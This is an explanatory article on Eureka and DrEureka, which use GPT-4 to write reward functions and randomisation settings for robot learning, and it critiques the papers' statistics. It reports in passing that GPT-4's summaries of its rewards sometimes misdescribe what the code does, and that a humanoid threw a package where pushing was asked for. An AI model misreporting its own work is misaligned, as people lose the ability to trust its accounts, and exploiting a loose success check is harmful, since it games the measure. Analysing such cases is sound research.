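# Eureka and DrEureka: reward functions written by language models for robot learning

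## Reward functions and how Eureka writes them

Eureka is a method for training simulated robots in which a large language model writes the reward function, the code that scores a robot's behaviour while it learns. Researchers at NVIDIA, the University of Pennsylvania, Caltech and the University of Texas at Austin released it in October 2023. It used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reported that its rewards beat those written by human experts on most of the tasks tested. A 2024 successor, DrEureka, extended the method to physical robots.

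Eureka and DrEureka both use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error. The policy is a controller, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to what it does. At each step of training, the reward function computes a number from the state of the robot and its surroundings. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum of these numbers, which are its only information about the task.

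One task in Eureka's test set is opening a cabinet drawer with a robot arm. The simplest reward is a sparse one, which is 1 whenever the drawer is open past a set point (0.39 in the simulator's units) and 0 otherwise. It states the task accurately, but an untrained arm moving at random almost never opens the drawer, so nearly every attempt scores 0, including near misses. A shaped reward gives credit for partial progress. One that GPT-4 wrote for this task adds up three terms, based on how close the gripper is to the handle, how close its two fingers are to the handle, and how far the drawer is open. With the gripper half a unit away, the first term is 1/(1 + 20 × 0.5), or about 0.09; at the handle it is 1. The drawer term grows exponentially, from 1 when the drawer is shut to roughly 2,400 at the success point, so an arm that has learned to reach the handle can earn much more reward by pulling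 the drawer open.

Practitioners mostly find such formulas by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 people at two US universities and the AI research divisions of two large companies who had designed a reward function in the past year. Of these, 22 (92%) had refined it by trial and error. In the human-written reward for a block-pushing task in Eureka's test set, the programmer left three abandoned, disabled formulas for the total reward in the file.

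Ma and colleagues cite the 92% to argue for automating reward design. They also attribute to the same survey the finding that 89% of practitioners call their own rewards sub-optimal. The survey doesn't report that figure, and no whole number of people out of 24 makes 89%. Booth and colleagues asked whether respondents had seen suboptimal behaviour after training, and let them tick more than one answer. Four ticked "No", so at most 20 of the 24 (83%) can have said yes. The "Yes" options received 31 of the 35 ticks, or 89%, which is probably where the figure came from. The error does little damage to the argument, because more than half of the respondents had seen a trained agent do badly, and seven had seen one exploit a loophole in the reward.

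### The reward design problem

Eureka's formal statement of its task goes back to Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Ma and colleagues cite a 2010 version). Singh and his co-authors distinguished the fitness function, F, which measures how well the agent achieved the actual goal, from the reward function, which is the signal the agent trains on. The best reward function is by definition the one that produces the fittest agent, and it need not resemble F.

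Singh and colleagues showed this with a small game. An agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every time step on which it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each a set of four numbers for the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Rewarding the agent only for being fed did very poorly. The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry only, 1.0 for being fed but thirsty, and 0.5 for being neither. When the agent was hungry, thirst therefore lowered its reward by 0.04, even though F ignores thirst. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst also penalised thirst, but the useful range was narrow. Some of the others kept the agent from getting thirsty but left it poorly fed.

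People are not good at finding that range. Booth and colleagues gave a version of the same game to 30 students and researchers with a background in reinforcement learning and asked each to train the best agent they could within an hour. Sixteen of the 30 (53%) handed in a reward function that failed to encode the task in at least some layouts of the grid. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that this is a fairly good state. The optimal policy under that reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. Most participants had ranked states by how good they seemed and not thought about how the rewards add up over time.

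The same study found that a reward function that works well with one training algorithm may fail with another. Booth and colleagues ranked 107 human-written reward functions by how well the resulting agents performed. The rankings under PPO and DDQN, two common training algorithms, were essentially uncorrelated, so it makes little sense to call a reward function good without naming the training algorithm.

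Ma and colleagues include the training algorithm, A, in their definition of the reward design problem. A takes a reward function R and returns a policy. Given a written description of the task and the code of the simulated environment, the problem is to write code for R that makes the policy's score, F(A(R)), as high as possible. No formula gives that score from the text of R, so the only way to evaluate a candidate is to train a policy on it and measure F. Reward design is therefore a search in which each step takes a lot of computation.

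People write F. In Eureka's experiments it came with the benchmarks. For the 20 tasks with two robot hands, it is usually a simple check of success, such as whether the bottle cap is more than 0.03 units from the bottle. For some other tasks it is a quantity, such as how long a pole stays balanced on a cart. The search assumes that F captures what its writers wanted.

### Language to Rewards and its templates

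GPT-4 had written rewards for robots before Eureka, but within tighter limits. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) describes L2R, a Google DeepMind system that calls GPT-4 twice. GPT-4 first turns the user's request into a description of the motion by filling in a hand-written template, then translates that description into calls to a hand-written library of reward terms. Each term measures the gap between a quantity and its target, such as the height of a four-legged robot's body and the height the user wants. The reward is minus the weighted sum of these gaps. GPT-4 sets the targets and weights but does not invent terms.

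L2R also uses model predictive control instead of training a policy. A program simulates a short stretch of the future, picks the actions that score best, carries out the first of them and plans again. The user sees the motion straight away and can correct it in words. Yu and colleagues report that L2R succeeded reliably on about 90% of 17 simulated tasks.

The drawback is that someone has to write the template and the library for each new kind of robot, and the rewards can express only what the library allows. For comparison, Ma and colleagues rebuilt L2R for their two-handed tasks, with main calls that brought two things closer together, moved them apart or matched their orientations. For pouring water from a kettle into a bucket, the model wrote six calls, all of the form "bring this near that". The human-written reward for the same task gives credit for moving the kettle's spout toward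 the bucket only once both hands are close to their handles, a condition those calls cannot express.

### Eureka's search

Eureka uses neither the template nor the library. GPT-4 receives a description of the task, some general advice on writing rewards, and part of the simulator's source code. The description can be as short as "To open the cabinet door". The code provides much more information, because its names and definitions show which quantities a reward could use. For a humanoid robot, these include the position and velocity of the torso, the joint angles and the direction of the target. A script keeps only the code that computes the robot's observations, which excludes any existing reward code. This also reduces the cost of using GPT-4 and lets the code for every environment fit into the model's context, the limited amount of text it can process at once.

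GPT-4 receives the same advice for every task. It must return a Python function that takes variables from the supplied code and outputs both the total reward and a list of its separate components. Ma and colleagues suggest passing components through an exponential to keep them in a fixed range. They also suggest giving each of these components its own constant, called a temperature, to set how sharply it responds. They include no finished reward function for GPT-4 to copy.

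Eureka then samples 16 independent answers to this prompt. Some of them crash, but it is unlikely that all of them will. If half of all answers were faulty, the chance that all 16 would be faulty is 1 in 65,536. In every environment that Ma and colleagues used, the first batch contained at least one reward function that ran.

Eureka trains a separate policy with each working candidate reward function, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps. It does this in Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs on graphics processors and can make learning up to a thousand times faster. Training is the slow part of the search and would be impractical without that speed. Eureka then measures F for each trained policy and picks the candidate whose policy scores highest.

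A single score is thin feedback, though. It ranks the rewards without giving any hint of which part of a reward worked. This is why GPT-4 had to list the components separately. During training Eureka records the value of every component, along with F and the length of the attempts, at regular checkpoints. A script puts these numbers into a fixed text, the reward reflection, with the maximum, mean and minimum of each. The text ends with rules of thumb for reading them:

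- If success stays near zero throughout, rewrite the whole reward.
- If a component hardly changes, the algorithm cannot optimise it as written, so rescale it, rewrite it or drop it.
- If one component is far larger than the others, rescale it.

GPT-4 is given the winning code and its reflection, then writes 16 new versions. Ma and colleagues call this evolutionary search, with GPT-4's edits replacing random mutation. The edits can change a constant, replace a formula or add a new term, whereas earlier automated searches mostly tuned numbers inside a fixed template.

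One round of the humanoid running task shows how GPT-4 uses the feedback. The reward had a speed term, exp(speed), and a posture term based on torso height. In the reflection, the speed term rose from about 1 to over 200, while the posture term stayed at about 3.3. In response to the flat posture term, GPT-4 rescaled both terms. A speed of 5 now earned about 2.7 instead of about 148, so the posture term was no longer negligible. GPT-4 also added a penalty for energy use, and the score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

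Between rounds, Eureka keeps only the initial instructions, the last round's best reward and the reflection on that reward in GPT-4's context, mainly because the context window was short. GPT-4 may therefore repeat something it tried two rounds earlier. If a round turns out worse than the one before, the next round still builds on the worse reward. Eureka stores the best reward of the whole run separately and outputs that one.

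Each run consists of five rounds of 16 candidate rewards. Ma and colleagues made five runs from scratch for each task, since a search like this can get stuck on a mediocre design. This produced 400 candidates per task, a few of which never ran. Each run took less than a day on one machine with eight A100 graphics processors, so five runs could take most of a week. Ma and colleagues add that four V100s, which are older and cheaper, would also be enough.

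One weakness of the ranking is that each candidate gets only one training run, although two runs with the same reward can score quite differently. The top scorer of 16 therefore probably owes some of its score to luck. After the search had chosen the final reward, Ma and colleagues trained five policies with it and averaged their scores, which makes the reported result fairer but could not affect the choice.

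### A worked example: the Shadow Hand

Ma and colleagues print two consecutive rewards from one of their searches, so readers can check GPT-4's reasoning against its code. The task is to turn an object to a target orientation with a simulated Shadow Hand, a five-fingered robotic hand. Each time the object gets within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of the target, the simulation counts a success and sets a new target. F is the number of successes in a row.

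GPT-4's first reward had a single term. The simulator stores an orientation as four numbers, called a quaternion. Multiplying the object's four numbers by the target's, pair by pair, and adding the results gives 1 for a perfect match. The code takes half the distance between this sum and 1, calls it the rotation difference, and sets the reward to exp(−20 × difference). The reward is 1 for a perfect match, 0.99 at the edge of success, and about 0.05 when the object is 90 degrees off. It therefore rises gradually as the object turns toward the target, whereas F changes only at the edge of success.

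The formula is flawed because a quaternion and its negative describe the same orientation. An object can match the target exactly while the sum is −1, which makes the reward almost zero. GPT-4's output never mentioned this, and its next version of the reward function kept the term unchanged.

Training on this reward reached a score of 9.29. According to the reflection, the rotation term rose from 0.03 to 0.31 by the second checkpoint and then stayed between 0.30 and 0.34, while the number of successes kept growing. Under the rules of thumb, values that flat were a reason to re-examine the term. GPT-4 wrote that the term was "mostly adequate" and that it would add a penalty for fast spinning of the object, to encourage stable behaviour.

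The new term is zero when the object's speed is 5 or less. Above 5 it is exp(−10 × (speed − 5)), and the code subtracts it from the reward. At a speed of 5.1 the penalty is exp(−1), or about 0.37, which is more than the rotation term was adding on average. At a speed of 6 it is exp(−10), or about 0.00005. GPT-4 said the new reward "applies a penalty for large angular velocities", but the penalty is largest just above 5 and fades to almost nothing as the object spins faster. The likely cause is the exponential that the prompt recommends. A negative exponent suits a reward for closeness, which should shrink with distance, but GPT-4 seems to have used the same pattern for a penalty that should grow with speed.

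The score still rose, from 9.29 to 10.43. Some of that 12% gain may be luck, since each candidate was trained only once and the winner was picked from 16. The band may also keep speeds low in practice. A policy that starts with slow movements is penalized as soon as it goes a little past 5, so it may learn to stay below that speed without ever reaching the much higher speeds that carry no penalty. The published numbers don't include the object's speed, so they can't be used to separate the two explanations.

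This mismatch makes no difference to the search, because Eureka selects on F and never checks whether GPT-4's account of a reward is true, but it matters to anyone who reads the code afterwards. Ma and colleagues count among Eureka's advantages that its rewards are clean, interpretable programs that people can inspect, and they are, compared with the cluttered human code for block-pushing. But here the variable name, `angular_velocity_penalty`, and GPT-4's summary both describe something that the arithmetic does not do. Writing the penalty as 1 − exp(−10 × (speed − 5)) would have made it grow with speed, as GPT-4's summary describes. The original shrinking form, with different constants, also appears in the paper's main illustration of how Eureka improves a reward.

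## Eureka against human-written rewards, and the pen-spinning result

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine come with Isaac Gym and range from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. The other 20 come from Dexterity, a benchmark in which two Shadow Hands work together on tasks such as throwing and catching an object or opening a bottle.

The Eureka paper compares Eureka's rewards with human, sparse and L2R rewards. The human rewards are the shaped ones that the benchmarks' researchers wrote. The sparse reward is F itself, used for training. The name "sparse" is misleading on some Isaac tasks, because F for the two running tasks is the distance gained at each step, which gives continual feedback.

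Ma and colleagues gave L2R an advantage by building its library from pieces of the human rewards where they could. L2R generated 80 candidates per task and never revised them. Eureka already outperformed it after one round, when it had tried the same number. L2R did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing the pole, but much worse on the tasks with hands.

Ma and colleagues trained five policies with each final reward. They measured F at ten points during each policy's training and used the highest value as that policy's score.

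### How the 83% and the 52% arise

According to the paper's abstract, Eureka outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The body of the paper reports that Eureka matches or exceeds the human reward on all nine Isaac tasks and on 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%, so the abstract's "outperforms" appears to include ties. The text doesn't give the number of ties.

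The 52% is an average of human-normalised scores:

(method − sparse) / |human − sparse|

A reward that does no better than the sparse one scores 0, and one that does as well as the human-written reward scores 1. Before averaging, Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3, because a few tasks had extreme values.

The clearest case is FrankaCabinet, the drawer-opening task, where one Eureka reward scored 11.98. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the success rate on this task at 0.04 with the sparse reward and 0.11 with the human-written one. Because those baselines differ by only 0.07, a policy that opens the drawer 88% of the time scores about 12. With the upper limit, a score of 11.98 adds 7 percentage points to the average improvement over 29 tasks; without it, the same score would have added 38. The lower limit favours Eureka because it hides how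 far any reward fell below the sparse one.

Even with the limits, the average depends heavily on tasks where the human reward worked badly, so the 52% is a poor guide to the gain on a typical task. On Kettle, the water-pouring task, policies trained with the human reward succeeded 11% of the time. If those trained with the sparse reward never succeeded, a success rate of 33% is enough to earn the maximum score of 3. Under the same assumption, a perfect policy scores only 1.11 on a task where the human reward gives a 90% success rate.

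### Fairness of the comparison

Eureka used F to choose each final reward from about 400 candidates, and Ma and colleagues then used F to grade the result. Each task had one human-written reward. Its author had probably tried several versions, but nobody recorded how many, or whether the author was trying to maximise F.

Some of the human-written rewards were clearly designed to do more than maximize F. In CatchUnderarm, where one hand throws an object to the other, the human-written reward gives credit for getting the object to the right position and orientation, while F measures only position. The human-written reward for the Isaac humanoid includes weights for upright posture and energy use, while F measures only progress. A reward designed only to maximize F therefore has an advantage when rewards are compared by F.

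The training settings favoured the human rewards, because Ma and colleagues used the benchmarks' own PPO settings, which the benchmark researchers had tuned to make those rewards work. Ma and colleagues suspect this is why policies learned less smoothly with Eureka's rewards. Their explanation is plausible, since Booth and colleagues found that a reward can do well under one algorithm and badly under another. The disadvantage was probably modest, though, because Eureka ran its whole search under the same settings and could keep whichever rewards suited them.

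Ma and colleagues also report that Eureka's lead on Dexterity is statistically significant. They pooled 100 training runs, five for each of the 20 tasks. The repeated runs account for luck in training but not in the search, since each task contributed only one final Eureka reward and another search might have ended with a worse one.

The comparison shows that an automated search with hundreds of trials can usually match or beat a benchmark's original reward, as measured by F. It can't show that GPT-4 designs rewards better than an expert would if given the same 400 trials and told to maximise F.

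### Copying, and rewards that disagree with human ones

GPT-4 might have reproduced human rewards from its training data. Ma and colleagues answer that both benchmarks were released around or after GPT-4's knowledge cut-off of September 2021, so its training data probably contained little about them. This argument is weaker for the Isaac tasks because, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, many of them are familiar in reinforcement learning research, even if this version of the code was new.

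The Eureka paper also reports how closely Eureka's rewards track the human-written ones on the Isaac tasks. The researchers computed both rewards at each step of a training run under a Eureka reward, then calculated the correlation. Most correlations were weak, and they tended to be weaker on harder tasks. This is good evidence that Eureka did not simply copy the human rewards, but weaker evidence that it found new ideas, because putting the same quantity through a steep exponential also lowers the correlation.

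A few Eureka rewards correlated negatively with the human reward and still outperformed it. The FrankaCabinet reward that scored 11.98 had a correlation of −0.30, and a Shadow Hand reward that scored 1.45 had a correlation of −0.26. Ma and colleagues conclude that Eureka can discover design principles that run against human intuition.

The rotation term in the Shadow Hand reward looks more like a mistake that the search left in than a principle that people had missed. Like the reward in the worked example, the code starts from the sum of the quaternion products, which is 1 or −1 for a perfect match and 0 when the object is half a turn away, the worst possible orientation. GPT-4 then took the smaller of the sum and 1 minus the sum as the "distance", and set the rotation term to exp(−0.5 × distance). When the sum is negative, this guides the hand well, because the term rises steadily toward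 the match and reaches 1.65 at −1. The term partly misleads the hand when the sum is positive, because it is 1 both at a perfect match and at half a turn away, and dips to 0.78 in between. The resulting policy still scored 45% above the human one.

### Which parts of Eureka matter

Ma and colleagues removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed. In one test, they gave GPT-4 only the values of F recorded during training, without the reward reflection's figures for each component. The average human-normalised score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, and it fell more on tasks with more complex robots. For this test, they averaged over the separate searches instead of taking the best one, which better shows how GPT-4 usually behaves.

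Ma and colleagues also tested whether revising rewards works better than sampling more of them. A single round of 32 first attempts did worse than two rounds of 16 on both benchmarks. They call the evolutionary search indispensable, but they made this comparison only at 32 candidates, not at the 80 used in Eureka's full search. They also show Eureka's score rising steadily over the five rounds, from below the human level to above it. The chart plots the score of the best reward found so far, which can never go down, so any rounds that produced worse rewards would not show.

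Replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered the scores, but Eureka still matched or beat the human reward on most Isaac tasks. Ma and colleagues also tested Eureka on a humanoid in MuJoCo, a different simulator whose code presents the robot's state as one long list of numbers. With almost the same prompts, Eureka wrote a reward that trained the humanoid to reach a forward speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the human reward.

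### Starting from a human reward

Eureka can also start from a human-written reward by treating it as the winner of the first round. Ma and colleagues tried this on several Dexterity tasks, some with good human rewards and some with bad ones. The result beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka on every task.

On Kettle, a single GPT-4 revision of the human-written reward raised success from 11% to 91%. Once both hands are in place, the human reward adds a pouring term, 0.5 − 2 × the distance from the spout to the bucket's handle. If the spout is more than 0.25 units away then, the term is negative, so the policy loses reward for getting both hands into place. GPT-4 changed the term to 1 − 2 × distance, which stays positive up to 0.5 units, and multiplied it by five. It also reduced the penalties for the hands' distance from the handles. The revision used no new variables, which fits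 Ma and colleagues' suggestion that people generally know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them.

In the CatchUnderarm example, the object's orientation had not improved during training, and GPT-4 wrote that it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation. Its change made the reward less sensitive instead. The human reward multiplied the rotation error by 0.2 inside an exponential, and GPT-4's version multiplied it by 0.1. Success rose from 33% to 64%, probably in part because F ignores orientation and the new reward gave it less weight. The new reward is better as measured by F, but it might not be better for someone who wants the object caught in the right orientation.

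### Later reruns with other models

Several later papers use Eureka as a baseline, which helps check the original results. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reran it on all 29 tasks. Gao and colleagues reran it on seven of the Isaac tasks and ten from Dexterity, and *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same 17.

| Rerun | Language model | Tasks | Eureka | Human reward |
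|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 7 Isaac | 0.63 | 1 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 7 Isaac | 2.00 | 1 |
| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | 9 Isaac | 1.61 | 1 |
| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | 20 Dexterity | 47% success | 46% success |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7 Isaac | 2.14 | 1 |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10 Dexterity | 66% success | not given |

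The Isaac figures are human-normalised scores, and the seven-task averages have no upper limit, so FrankaCabinet inflates them. Without that task, the average drops from 2.00 to about 1.19 with GPT-4o and from 2.14 to about 1.64 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4o, Eureka scores below the human reward on both running tasks, while with DeepSeek-V4-Flash it scores above the human reward on all the tasks other than FrankaCabinet.

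The newer model may not be the only reason for the improvement between those two reruns. Liu and colleagues trained the final policies for 20,000 rounds of PPO and took the human scores from Gao and colleagues instead of retraining with the human rewards. Their own method, MLREF, scored 10.77 on the ant task even with GPT-4o, while the best score Gao and colleagues got with that model was 7.10. Longer training could explain much of the difference.

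On the two-handed tasks, Yang and colleagues found almost no difference between Eureka and the human-written rewards. Gao and colleagues, using GPT-4o-mini, found that Eureka did well on tasks where the human-written rewards often failed, such as those with kettles and doors. But it reached less than half the human-written rewards' success rate on three tasks where those rewards worked well: placing an object in a bucket, opening a bottle and stacking blocks. Eureka seems most useful where the existing reward is bad.

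These reruns put Eureka at some disadvantage. On the Isaac tasks, they gave it about 80 candidates or fewer per task, roughly what one search uses, whereas Ma and colleagues took the best of five searches. Each paper also presents a rival method, so its authors had little reason to get the best results from Eureka.

The rival methods address real weaknesses in Eureka's search. Yang and colleagues found that Eureka's performance got worse during the search on 23% of the Isaac tasks. In three-quarters of those cases the language model had changed only the numbers in the reward, not its components, and on one task it kept switching between the same few settings. In their method, the language model proposes the components and a standard optimisation program sets the numbers. It scored 3.42 on Isaac and 68% on Dexterity. Eureka keeps only the best reward from the last round, whereas RF-Agent keeps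 a tree of earlier rewards, and MLREF keeps a pool of useful components and goes back to an earlier version when a round fails. The gains are uneven. In Liu and colleagues' rerun on ten two-handed tasks, ordinary Eureka averaged 66%, RF-Agent 65% and MLREF 71%.

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) ran Eureka with a stronger model, GPT-5, on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks outside its original test. Its success rate was higher than that of the human-written shaped rewards on both sets. In one task, the instruction was to push a package to a target, but the humanoid threw it there. The success measure checked only whether the package arrived.

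### Pen spinning

In Eureka's best-known demonstration, a simulated Shadow Hand spins a pen between its fingers. Ma and colleagues built the task by replacing the cube in the Isaac Shadow Hand environment with a pen, and left the physics settings unchanged.

Ma and colleagues trained the pen-spinning policy in two stages. Eureka first wrote a reward for turning the pen to randomly chosen orientations, and the policy learned to do that. They then gave this policy a fixed sequence of orientations that make up a spin. Each time the pen reached one, the simulation set the next as the target, and after the last it returned to the first. The policy continued training with the same reward and learned to spin the pen for many cycles in a row.

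GPT-4 wrote a reward for turning a pen to any given orientation, not for spinning it. People supplied the sequence of orientations and the two-stage training, an example of curriculum learning. Both stages were necessary, because neither the first-stage policy nor a policy trained on the sequence from scratch could complete a single cycle.

All of these policies used a Eureka reward. The experiment is good evidence for the curriculum, but Ma and colleagues report no run that used a human-written reward in the same two stages. The experiment therefore did not test their statement that manual reward engineering had not previously made such tasks feasible. That statement is about what others had achieved.

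Work on robotic pen spinning began before Eureka. *Lessons from Learning to Spin "Pens"* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) cites a high-speed robot hand that spun a real pen in 2006, using an accurate model of the object. It also cites promising simulated results from 2021 by Charlesworth and Montana, who combined reinforcement learning with trajectory optimisation, a way of planning a whole sequence of movements. Ma and colleagues claim a first specifically for rapid pen-spinning tricks on a simulated Shadow Hand.

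Wang and colleagues then got a learned policy to spin pen-like objects continuously on a real robot, a four-fingered Allegro Hand. They wrote the reward themselves. It gives credit for rotation and penalises wasted effort and tilting the pen. Policies trained without the tilt penalty looked similar in simulation but produced tilted spins that rarely worked on the real hand.

The first policy they trained relied on information that only a simulator can provide, such as the pen's exact shape and friction. They recorded its movements and replayed them on the real hand without feedback, keeping 45 attempts in which the object made more than a full turn. They also trained a second policy on simulated data, with only the hand's joint positions and the policy's previous commands as input. They then fine-tuned this second policy on the 45 real recordings to produce the final controller.

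Wang and colleagues counted a rotation of at least 180 degrees as a success. The final controller's success rate ranged from 47% to 81% over ten objects, seven of which it had never handled. A vision-based policy that went straight from simulation to the real hand never succeeded with eight of the ten objects. It usually turned the object by 90 degrees and then dropped it. Wang and colleagues concluded that varying the simulator's physics during training could not close the gap between simulation and reality for this task without some real data.

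Researchers still use simulated pen spinning as a test. *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) includes it among eight simulated tasks for robot hands, along with others such as turning a nut on a bolt and balancing a ball on a tray.

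## DrEureka: from simulation to real robots

All of Eureka's tests took place in simulation. A simulator only approximates friction, motors and contact, and a policy trained in one can depend on the approximation. It may learn a gait that needs a floor with perfectly even grip, or score well by driving the motors harder than real ones can withstand. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with pen spinning.

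One common remedy is domain randomisation. The training program varies friction, mass and other physical parameters so that the policy learns to work in a range of conditions, ideally including the real ones. Engineers usually choose the ranges by hand, which is difficult. A narrow range can leave the policy unprepared for real conditions, while a very wide one can include conditions in which it learns nothing useful.

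*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 both to write the reward and to choose the ranges. It looks for the combination that makes the trained policy score highest on F in the real world. Searching over rewards and ranges together would take a lot of computation, so DrEureka finds a reward first and then the ranges.

### From safety instruction to randomisation settings

DrEureka begins with a Eureka search but adds a safety instruction to the prompt. One of the test robots was the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged machine. Its prompt specifies a forward speed of exactly 2 metres per second (m/s) and states that the policy will run on a real robot. It also calls for steady movement, a level torso at a height of about 0.34 metres, and legs that move smoothly and stay within their joint limits. Ma and colleagues could have added safety penalties to a finished reward instead, but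 they would have had to weight the penalties by hand, and too heavy a penalty makes the robot overcautious.

GPT-4's final reward for the Go1 multiplies five terms:

exp(−|speed − 2|) × exp(−5 × height error) × exp(−5 × tilt) × (1 if all joints are within limits, otherwise 0) × exp(−0.1 × change in action)

Under DrEureka's reward, a robot running at the right speed with its torso 10 cm too low gets at most 61% of the full reward. If any joint is past its limit, the robot gets no reward at that moment. The human-written reward adds up 12 terms, so good speed can make up for bad posture.

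The search still ranks candidate reward functions by F, which for this task measures only how close the robot is to the target speed, so a safer gait does not improve a candidate's rank. Safety instructions appear only in the prompt, and GPT-4 must write them into the reward for them to have any effect.

The winning reward comes with a policy trained under the simulator's default physics. DrEureka uses this policy to build the reward-aware physics prior (RAPP). It changes one physical parameter at a time, leaves the others at their defaults, and runs the policy. A value counts as feasible if the policy still meets a set success criterion. The lowest and highest feasible values become the limits for that parameter. This takes little compute because the policy is not retrained.

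GPT-4 then receives the list of parameters with their RAPP ranges, chooses which ones to randomise, and sets a narrower range for each. The prompt warns that more randomisation makes the task harder to learn on a fixed training budget. DrEureka samples 16 independent answers. One of them, for the Go1, included these ranges:

| Parameter | Values searched | RAPP range | GPT-4's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
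| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Bounciness | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Added mass | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Shift in centre of mass | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Motor strength | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Joint damping | 0 to 10 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Change in gravity | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

RAPP did not narrow the range for friction. The first policy passed at both ends of the search, so GPT-4 received the full range of 0 to 10. GPT-4 itself cut this to 0.5 to 5, with the comment that the new range would cover surfaces such as tiles, grass and dirt. RAPP helped far more with parameters whose sensible scale is hard to guess from the name, such as the centre of mass, whose range it cut by a factor of 100.

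RAPP varies one parameter at a time, so it cannot detect when a policy works with either weak motors or a heavy load but fails with both. It also keeps every value between the lowest and highest that passed, including any that failed.

Finally, DrEureka trains policies with each of the 16 settings. The policies' simulated scores are not comparable because each policy trained under different physics, and Ma and colleagues had no other way to predict which would work best on the robot. They tested all 16 in the real world and reported both the best and the average. Among DrEureka's limitations, they list that it has no method for selecting a policy, does not use camera input, and keeps the ranges fixed during training.

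### Walking on the Go1

The main test took place on a 5-metre track in the lab. The baseline was an existing open-source design for the same robot, with a reward and randomisation ranges written by people.

| Reward | Randomisation | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Plain Eureka | None | 0 | 0 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Human | 1.35 | 4.83 |
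| DrEureka | Whole RAPP range | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| DrEureka | Random choice within RAPP | 0.98 | 2.81 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4 without RAPP | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4 with RAPP, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4 with RAPP, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |

According to the paper's introduction, the robot moved 34% faster with DrEureka than with the human design across several terrains. In the lab, DrEureka's best policy was 39% faster and its average policy 26% faster. Ma and colleagues tested only the best policy on the other terrains (artificial grass, an outdoor pavement, and the lab track with socks on the robot's feet), so the 34% figure is presumably for that policy.

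The average score is a better guide to DrEureka's performance than the best policy's score, because the best policy was selected using the same real-world tests that produced its score. The tests on other terrains are a fairer check of that policy because they were not used to select it. It matched or beat the human design in all of them.

The policy trained with the human design also had a broader task. It learned to follow a range of commanded speeds, which a curriculum gradually raised. Ma and colleagues then tested it at 2 m/s, the only speed DrEureka's policies were trained for. But DrEureka's reward needed no curriculum, and when the researchers removed the curriculum from the human reward in simulation, the robot made little progress.

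Most of the gain in real speed seems to come from the randomisation rather than the reward. DrEureka's reward with the human-chosen ranges reached 1.35 m/s, barely more than the fully human design. The ranges GPT-4 chose raised that to 1.66 m/s on average. GPT-4's judgement mattered, because random choices within the same RAPP limits did worse than no randomisation. Using the whole of every RAPP range also did worse than using GPT-4's ranges. Ma and colleagues think the wide friction range made the robot push too hard, and torque readings from the real robot's hips support this explanation.

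The plain Eureka policy had neither the safety instruction nor randomisation. In simulation it ran at 1.83 m/s, dragging three feet and a hip along the ground, while a DrEureka policy that also trained without randomisation ran at 1.70 m/s. On the real robot, the Eureka policy fell on its face at the starting line and the DrEureka policy walked at 1.21 m/s. Since neither used randomisation, the difference comes from the reward. But the safety instruction also specifies the torso height, a level posture and joint limits, so the comparison tests a human description of a good gait as much as a request for safety.

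Removing RAPP was almost as damaging. When GPT-4 had only the names of the parameters, 15 of the 16 policies were jerky and dangerous on the robot, and many immediately tripped its motor protection. The count was the same when GPT-4 had the full search ranges instead. Ma and colleagues scored those policies as 0 m/s. The average over 16 policies was 0.09 m/s, so the one remaining policy without RAPP ran at about 1.4 m/s, faster than the human design. Reporting only the best of 16 would have made GPT-4 without RAPP look competitive.

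The failures without RAPP are also reasonable evidence that GPT-4 had not memorised the human-chosen ranges, which were public. If it had, it should have been able to produce workable ranges from the parameter names alone. The failures don't rule out that GPT-4 had seen the human-written reward.

Ma and colleagues also compared DrEureka with two standard search methods that adjust the ranges after each round of real-world tests. Both had the same budget as DrEureka, 16 settings. The better one, the cross-entropy method, repeatedly samples new settings close to the most successful ones. It reached 1.46 m/s when it started from the RAPP ranges and 0 when it didn't. It took 10 hours, and the other method, Bayesian optimisation, took 20. DrEureka, whose 16 settings can train in parallel, took 3. Sixteen trials is very few for methods that learn from their own results, so the comparison is better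 evidence about small budgets than about which approach is better in general.

### Rotating a cube

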